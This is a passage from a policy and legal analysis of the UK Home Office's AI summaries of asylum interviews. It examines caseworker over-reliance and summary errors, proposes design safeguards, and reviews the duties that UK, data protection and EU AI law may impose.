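If caseworkers behave the same way, reading the transcript can correct for a misleading summary. But the participants were reading a few short reviews, and they read them at once. A caseworker has to find the relevant answers in a long document and may look mainly for passages that fit the summary. Affolter describes Swiss caseworkers who formed a feeling about an applicant and then looked for support for it in the text, and reading a summary first could produce such a feeling.

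The participants also underestimated the effect of the AI summaries. They consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even where the summary had influenced them more. This is one reason to doubt the 11 pilot users who felt that ACS had not influenced their decisions and could not do so, because it replaces no stage of the process. A summary can influence a decision by directing attention to some answers and away from others.

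The users also had reason not to admit that a summary had swayed them. They were taking part in their own department's evaluation, and the admission could have sounded like saying that they had not weighed all the evidence. Specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so there were fewer serious errors to mislead anyone. Only 11 users were interviewed, and even if all of them understood their own reasoning perfectly and spoke frankly, as many as 24 per cent of users in general could have felt influenced.

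### Transcript first or summary first

The order in which caseworkers read the documents is probably the easiest thing to change. Wang and colleagues' results support reading the transcript first, since this order weakened the summary's influence without weakening the transcript's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, cites two further findings that support this order. People rely less on an AI recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. When a model helps people with knowledge work, its fluent text can make them feel they understand the material well when they have learned very little.

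The drawback of reading the summary after the transcript is that it cannot orient someone who is new to the case, though it could still serve as a refresher. Software could enforce this order by opening the summary only after the caseworker has gone through the transcript. The Home Office has already limited what its other tool, APS, can do, partly to avoid over-reliance, and APS users have to open the full country policy document.

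If caseworkers must give a provisional decision before they see the summary, one who has written "not credible" may then defend that view. It would be safer to ask for a list of the answers that seemed uncertain or hard to reconcile, which the caseworker could then compare with the summary.

### References and quotations

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase people's reliance on AI, but reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Question numbers beside each statement, which the pilot's summaries lacked, should make checking that easy. But they help only if caseworkers use them, and a caseworker may instead take their presence as proof that the summary is accurate.

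A tool could also provide references without making claims about the testimony. The Open Rights Group's legal opinion contrasts ACS with "simply indexing or organising" the source material, in a passage quoted by Electronic Immigration Network. An index, like the question numbers in the short overview of the invented interview, could omit a topic or give the wrong number, but it could not report four or five men as five. The caseworker would have to read the answers to learn what the applicant said, so an index would save less time than a summary.

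The summary could quote the transcript where the exact wording matters. Quoting "maybe four or five" preserves the doubt, and ordinary software can check that the quoted words appear in the transcript. But the model still has to choose which words to quote, and an accurate quotation can mislead without the question it answers. For example, the invented applicant's "No" would mislead if the summary left out the question "Was it reported?"

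Quotation marks can also make the interpreter's English seem like the applicant's exact words. A note at the top of the summary could remind the caseworker of this, and someone should check the audio recording whenever a refusal depends on a single word.

### Conflicting answers side by side

For inconsistencies, a table would be clearer than a paragraph. The invented interview would produce something like this:

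| Subject | One answer | Another answer | Applicant's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention by police | Screening interview: the police had never detained him | Questions 4 to 7: men held him, and a neighbour told him last month that they were police | "I did not know then that they were police" (question 10) |
| Length of detention | "Three days" (question 7) | "No, two" (question 7) | He corrected himself at once |

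A table has a space for each version, and the caseworker can see from an empty cell in the last column that the applicant may not have had a chance to explain. To include the screening interview, ACS would need the record of it as well as the transcript of the substantive interview.

Caseworkers may read a table of differences as a list of lies. Every refugee in Herlihy's study of repeated interviews gave accounts that differed, so most honest applicants would have something in the table. Negative AI summaries also affected Wang and colleagues' participants more than positive ones did. The table should therefore have a neutral heading and leave out trivial differences and compatible statements, such as "March" and "March or April". No experiment appears to have tested such a table on asylum caseworkers, so the department should find out whether it makes them fairer or only more suspicious.

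### Keeping the summary out of the refusal letter

A rule about citations could limit the harm from a bad summary. Every reason for refusal that relies on the interview would have to cite the question and answer in the transcript, so the caseworker would have to look at the original words before using them against the applicant. A caseworker about to write that the applicant "said five police officers came" would open questions 3 and 4 and find that he had not. The rule would also be easy to audit. The department samples 2 per cent of decisions for quality, according to Tuckett, and the checkers could look up the cited answers.

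The rule would not remove the summary's influence altogether. Calder and colleagues describe a similar problem in magistrates' courts, where the people who rule that evidence is inadmissible also decide whether the defendant is guilty. They have to disregard the evidence, but it may still affect them. A caseworker who has formed a poor impression from the summary can usually find something in a long transcript to support it. The rule also does not help when the summary leaves out an explanation, or when it hides a real contradiction and the caseworker grants asylum, since a grant needs no reasons for refusal.

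Caseworkers may also break the rule. Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum decision letters and interviews, although the department does not permit Copilot for this work. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. When an MP asked in March 2026 about operating procedures and guidance for APS and ACS, the minister said that APS had no standard operating procedure, and he did not mention one for ACS, according to Parallel Parliament. He said that all staff had to complete a general AI course in 2025 and that caseworkers had received training on APS.

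The rule may soon have to cover software as well as people. In December 2025 the Home Office said, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, that it was working on an "asylum letter writing assistant". If that tool drew on the ACS summary, a mistake could pass from one model's output into another's and reach the refusal letter without anyone typing it. Giving the assistant the transcript instead would prevent this, though the assistant could still make its own mistakes.

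### Showing the reader what is missing

None of these changes helps much when the summary leaves out a fact. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype meant to show such gaps. A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before a trial, and the transcript can run to hundreds of pages. Lawyers use AI summaries of depositions to assess a case early.

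The prototype uses a language model to list the facts in the transcript, each with the page and line numbers that support it. A model then compares the summary with the list and marks every fact as fully present, partly present or missing. It also checks whether the summary's own citations support its statements. In one example, a summary gave the value of a "life insurance policy" as $10 million. The cited passage contained the amount but nothing to show that the policy was life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient.

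The lawyer sees the transcript, the summary and these results side by side, and decides what to change. Another screen compares two summaries of the same deposition. It uses different colours to highlight facts found in both summaries and facts found in only one, and lists the facts that both leave out. This could be useful for ACS, because the same transcript can produce a different summary each time. Facts that appeared in only one summary would be a good place for a caseworker to start checking.

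The list could help people find omissions for the same reason that it helps model judges. A caseworker who saw "He explained why he had denied being detained by police (question 10): missing" could find the answer immediately. But a model wrote the list too, and if it overlooked a fact that the summary also omitted, the prototype would not flag the omission. If the list recorded "The men were police" without mentioning the neighbour, the prototype would mark "five police officers" as supported.

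Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts from civil cases, averaging about 3,760 lines. They report no experiment with lawyers, so there is no evidence yet that the prototype helps anyone catch more errors or work faster. Lewis works for Nextpoint, which also supported the research with a gift. The paper cites a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in summaries and reduced their editing time. That result is as ambiguous as the Home Office's 23-minute figure, since people may edit faster because checking is easier or because they check less.

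A useful trial would give caseworkers the same faulty summaries with and without the list, and record how many errors they caught, how many correct statements they wrongly changed and how long they took. The list should leave out some of the planted omissions, because a caseworker who has dealt with every item on it may assume that nothing else is wrong.

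## What applicants are told, and what the law requires

Applicants know what they said at interview, so they could often spot an omission in the summary faster than a caseworker. They can correct the interview record, but the Home Office does not show them the summary or tell them that a model wrote one.

### What applicants can correct

Under the Home Office's interview guidance, applicants receive a copy of the transcript and can submit corrections. They or their lawyers can also obtain the audio recording. Correcting the transcript may be hard in practice, because it is in English and few adults bring a lawyer to the interview. In the Migrants' Rights Network's *The Digital Hostile Environment*, research participants reported widespread errors in names, dates of birth and interview transcripts, and wanted to know more about how to challenge them.

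Applicants have no such right for the summary. In August 2026 the asylum minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in a letter quoted by Illingworth that the department does not specifically tell applicants when it has used AI on their claim. An MP had asked in April how applicants learn about the use of AI and how errors are handled. Turley's predecessor, Alex Norris, replied that the department releases no "process and/or tooling details" to claimants, according to Parallel Parliament. He mentioned quality control and feedback mechanisms, but no way for an applicant to report a mistake.

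The Home Office explained in a freedom of information response, quoted in the Open Rights Group's legal opinion, that it regards the summary as an additional aid and that the caseworker still has to review the full transcript. On this view the summary is like the notes an official makes while reading a file, which nobody would expect the official to send to the applicant for approval. The comparison is reasonable only if caseworkers take their facts from the transcript, because they did not write the summary and may not know what it leaves out.

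Showing applicants the summary before the decision would also have drawbacks. It would add a step to every claim, and many applicants would need a translation. Applicants would probably correct the errors that harmed them and ignore those that helped, so disclosure would prevent more wrongful refusals than wrongful grants. But it would do little to help a dishonest applicant improve a story, since applicants already have the transcript.

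### The status of the legal opinion

Three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, set out the most detailed legal case against ACS in an opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tools banned. They signed it in February 2026 and the group published it in March. The opinion is legal advice, not a court judgment.

No court appears to have ruled on whether ACS is lawful. The Open Rights Group's October briefing mentions no such ruling, though the group had every reason to publicise a favourable one. The Upper Tribunal's decision in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) concerns false material generated by AI and the supervision of lawyers, not the department's summaries.

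Open Rights Group announced the opinion under the title *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, but the barristers are more careful. They call the failure to inform applicants "likely to be unlawful", while on most other points they describe risks, or breaches that would occur if certain things were true. They wrote before the national roll-out and could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material. Norris has since told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence.

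A Home Office spokesperson responded that "AI will not decide asylum claims", according to *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, an article reposted by Newswav. The barristers accept that a caseworker makes the decision. Their main concern, which the response does not answer, is what happens if that caseworker relies on a faulty summary.

### The duty to consider everything material

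*Karanakaran*, the judgment on uncertain facts, also requires asylum decision-makers to take everything material into account. The barristers add that courts examine asylum decisions especially closely and expect the reasons to show that the caseworker properly considered every point in the applicant's favour. In their view, software processing a fact does not count as the caseworker considering it.

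The applicant in the invented interview explained at question 10 why he had previously denied being detained by the police. If the summary omits this explanation and the caseworker refuses him for failing to give one, the caseworker has overlooked material evidence. The government says in Parallel Parliament that caseworkers must read everything and that quality checks assess whether they considered all the documents. The barristers agree that there would be no problem if the caseworker properly considered the whole transcript. They therefore disagree with the government mostly about what caseworkers do in practice. A check that the caseworker considered the transcript may not reveal whether they noticed his answer to question 10.

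The department also has a duty to inform itself before it acts, which lawyers call the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 case. According to the Open Rights Group's opinion, the Home Office should have measured the tool's errors, its effect on decisions and any bias, and compared it with alternatives, before adopting it, and should then have kept monitoring all of these. The Home Office can cite its pilot and the 203 summaries its experts later checked. Its case is weaker on alternatives, because it has published nothing to show that it considered, for example, an index to the transcript.

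### Mistakes of fact

A court can overturn a decision that rests on a mistake of fact only under four conditions, which the Court of Appeal set out in *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), an asylum case. The mistake must be about an existing fact, which can include whether evidence on a point was available. The correct fact must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable. The applicant and their advisers must not be responsible for the mistake. Finally, the mistake must have played a material, though not necessarily decisive, part in the reasoning.

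Suppose the Home Office refuses the invented applicant because he "said five police officers came" and his lawyer's complaint mentions four. He would have a strong argument, because the refusal relies on a mistake he did not cause, and anyone can check in the transcript that he said "maybe four or five". His argument would be weaker if the Home Office called his description of the cellar vague because the summary had left out the smell of diesel and the school bell. Vagueness is a matter of judgement, and the caseworker could say that the description was still vague with those details included.

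The barristers think a 9 per cent error rate and the lack of references to the transcript create a significant risk of such mistakes. The government has given no separate answer on this point and relies again on caseworkers reading the evidence. The test matters most to people who cannot have a judge decide the facts afresh, such as those whose claims the Home Office certifies as clearly unfounded. They have no right of appeal and have to ask for judicial review, in which a court considers whether the decision was lawful.

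### Procedural fairness

People affected by an official decision should have a fair chance to respond to the material it is based on. The barristers argue that this gives asylum applicants a right to know that the department is using AI and how it is using it, and to see the summary. They think the argument is strongest for ACS, because applicants are well placed to correct an account of their own words.

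They cite cases from other fields for comparison. In one, *Eisai* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that NICE, which assesses medicines for the National Health Service, should have given a drug company a working version of the economic model it used. The Home Office could reply that NICE relied on the model, while caseworkers are supposed to rely on the transcript. A court might therefore decline to recognise a general right to see every summary.

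An applicant has a stronger case for seeing the summary when a contradiction exists only there. The interviewer is supposed to raise important inconsistencies, but cannot raise one that a model introduces after the interview. The applicant will first hear of it in the refusal letter unless the caseworker writes to them before deciding, as Home Office guidance allows. Even a court that rejected a general right to see summaries might find this unfair.

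### Accuracy and correction under data protection law

A summary of an asylum interview is personal data and often includes sensitive information about the applicant's politics, religion or sexuality. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the Home Office must handle this information transparently, keep it accurate and explain what it is for. Applicants can ask for a copy and for corrections. The barristers say the department would breach these rules if ACS produced an inaccurate summary, if nobody told applicants about the tool, or if the department prevented them from seeing and correcting the output.

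The advantage of this argument over the previous ones is that applicants do not have to prove that the summary affected the decision. But it does not settle how accurate a summary has to be. *Accuracy of training data and model outputs* reports that respondents to a consultation by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, generally agreed that this depends on the model's purpose. The Home Office could argue that a document meant for orientation can be less precise. That may excuse an omission, since every summary is incomplete, but it hardly excuses attributing "five police officers" to someone who never said it.

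The law exempts cases in which these rights would prejudice immigration control. The barristers cannot see how correcting an interview summary would do so. The exemption changed after the Open Rights Group and the campaign group the3million challenged an earlier version in court.

The government says in an answer on Parallel Parliament that, before the pilots, it completed a data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to people's information. In April it had not decided whether to publish the assessment, and the Open Rights Group has since obtained only redacted versions. An assessment may show that officials considered the risks, but it does not correct an individual summary. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* advises organisations to build data protection safeguards into their systems, which makes it easier to respond when people exercise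 their rights. To follow this advice, ACS should at least make it possible to find the exact summary a caseworker saw.

### The equality duty

The public sector equality duty, in the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people with characteristics such as race, sex or disability. It governs only how they make decisions. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and the claimant did not have to prove any bias.

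The Home Office could breach this duty by failing to investigate whether, for example, summaries were worse for people of some nationalities, though a single bad summary would not be a breach. The department completed an equality impact assessment before the pilots, and said in April that it intended to publish an updated version once ACS was fully operational, according to Parallel Parliament. In October, Illingworth still listed the equality assessments among the unpublished documents.

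The department may have done more to comply with the duty than it has made public. But because the pilot was too small to test all characteristics, the department would probably need both the assessment from before the pilots and results from later monitoring to defend itself in court.

### The AI Playbook and the algorithm register

The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, requires departments to make people aware of an AI system so that they can contest its effects, to provide ways to challenge decisions, and to have humans check high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Not telling asylum applicants about ACS is hard to reconcile with the first requirement.

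However, the Playbook is guidance, not legislation. Public bodies generally have to follow their own policies unless they have a good reason not to, but the barristers doubt that this rule covers the Playbook as a whole. They think courts would more likely use the Playbook to help judge whether the Home Office had acted reasonably and fairly. The rule would cover a specific Home Office policy on AI in asylum decisions, they say, which gives the department a reason not to write one.

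Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and that it referred to the pilots in its explanation. That explanation makes sense for the pilots, which ended in 2024, before the Playbook existed, but not for the national roll-out of ACS, which began more than a year after the Playbook was published.

Central government departments must also describe their algorithmic tools in a public register, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Home Office has one entry, for a tool that sorts visitor visa applications. According to Illingworth, the Home Office says that work on the asylum tools began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have already registered their summarising tools. An entry for ACS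 would help researchers and lawyers understand the tool, but applicants could not learn from it whether a caseworker had used the tool on their claim.

### Tracing a contradiction back to the summary

When the invented applicant receives the refusal letter about the "five police officers", he should first compare it with question 3 of the transcript. If "five" had appeared there too, he would need the audio recording to check whether the interpreter or typist had made a mistake.

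He should appeal within the 14-day limit without waiting to see the summary. The Home Office normally has a month to answer a request for personal data, or up to three months if the request is complex. More than 80,000 appeals were pending at the end of 2025, so he would probably receive the summary before his hearing.

| Record | What it could show | How he could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and audio recording | What he said, and whether anyone misrecorded it | From the Home Office after the interview |
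| The summary that the caseworker saw | Whether it contained the mistake | Request for personal data |
| A log of the documents the caseworker opened | Whether the caseworker looked at the transcript before refusing | Request for personal data, if the log exists |
| Any expert review or inbox report about this summary | Whether the department already knew of the mistake | Request for personal data |
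| The prompt and model version | Whether the instructions made such mistakes more likely | Freedom of information request, though the Home Office has refused to publish the prompt, or a court order |

The request should also cover copies that contractors hold for the department. The Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* names Methods Analytics as the company that helped develop the tools.

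If both the summary and the letter contain "five police officers", the mistake very probably came from the summary, because the transcript does not contain those words. If the summary has "maybe four or five men", the caseworker must have introduced the mistake some other way. A mistaken letter alone does not show that the summary was at fault, because errors in asylum decisions are common without ACS. Lenegan reports that the National Audit Office found "significant or fail errors" in 42 per cent of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025, before the tool's national roll-out.

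If the department has not kept the summary, running ACS again will not replace it, because the output varies from run to run and the department may have changed the model or prompt since. According to Parallel Parliament, Norris told Parliament that all questions put to "the tool" are logged and auditable. But caseworkers put questions to APS, the policy search tool, and he did not say whether the department keeps every ACS summary. The department should keep each summary with the claim and record its date, model version and prompt version.

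The applicant does not need any of this to answer the alleged contradiction on appeal. The judge decides the facts afresh, so the applicant can point to the transcript. The summary could still help him challenge the rest of the letter. If it turned his estimate into a definite number and left out his description of the cellar, he could argue that a finding of vagueness came from the same faulty document. His lawyer could also ask the Home Office to withdraw the refusal before the hearing.

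### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help public authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence. The Act does not bind the Home Office, but it shows how a law written for AI treats a tool like ACS.

The Act has an exception for preparatory tasks. A system on the list is not high-risk if it only prepares for an assessment and does not pose a significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the outcome. The exception does not apply if the system profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their reliability or behaviour. A supplier that relies on the exception must document its reasoning.

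The Act's preamble gives indexing, searching and text processing as examples of preparatory file handling. A tool that listed the questions about detention would probably qualify as preparatory. A summariser can influence the outcome if caseworkers judge credibility partly from its summaries. In that case, its supplier should not be able to rely on the exception by arguing that the product only prepares the file. A rule that caseworkers must read the transcript would support that argument only if they followed the rule.

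If the tool is high-risk, the authority using it must tell applicants that AI is helping to make decisions about them. It must also assign trained people to oversee the system. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions. These duties would give applicants more than the Home Office now offers. The EU's register would be less useful to them because entries for asylum systems go into a section that the public cannot see.

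These duties under the AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 7 May the Council of the EU and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, as Johari (2026) explains. The later date applies only if both institutions have since formally adopted the change. Europe's general data protection law already gives applicants rights to see and correct their data, regardless of the AI Act.

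### Summaries on appeal

Judges may use AI summaries too. Immigration judges have been trained to use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents. The judiciary's 2025 guidance on AI, which covers judges in England and Wales, lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, but judges should make sure that the summary is accurate. The guidance advises against using AI for legal research and analysis, and holds judges personally responsible for what they produce in their own names.

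The barristers' opinion for the Open Rights Group describes some benefit from summaries in court cases. A judge managing a case with a great deal of correspondence could use a summary to find the real points of dispute. At the hearing, the parties could correct any misunderstanding and point out letters that the summary had missed. An asylum applicant has no such opportunity to correct a summary before the Home Office decides.

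A hearing offers less protection if the judge uses the summary when writing the decision, or if the applicant has no lawyer to notice the mistake. Under the judiciary's guidance, judges do not generally have to disclose their preparatory work, so the applicant may not know about this summary either. A judge's tool could also repeat an error from ACS, since different models tend to drop the same kinds of hedge. Judges should therefore check any finding about an inconsistency against the transcript, as caseworkers should.

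The appeal is also part of the government's best defence under human rights law. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids returning anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment, and requires a rigorous assessment of that risk. The barristers think using ACS without adequate safeguards would probably breach this requirement, but they count a robust appeals process as one of those safeguards.

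The opinion cites a report in *The Times* that each asylum appeal costs about £4,000. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs £30, the 23 minutes that ACS saved per transcript in the pilot are worth £11.50. One extra appeal for every 350 or so summaries would then cancel out the saving, before counting any harm to the applicant.

The Immigration and Asylum Bill would replace the present system with a new appeals body. In observations published by the Electronic Immigration Network in August 2026, UNHCR warned that good legal representation would matter even more if the people deciding appeals were not legally qualified. It also objected to automatically counting late evidence against an appellant. Under the Bill, missing a deadline could damage the appellant's credibility. An applicant who had to wait months for the Home Office to release a faulty summary might harm his case by submitting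 it late.
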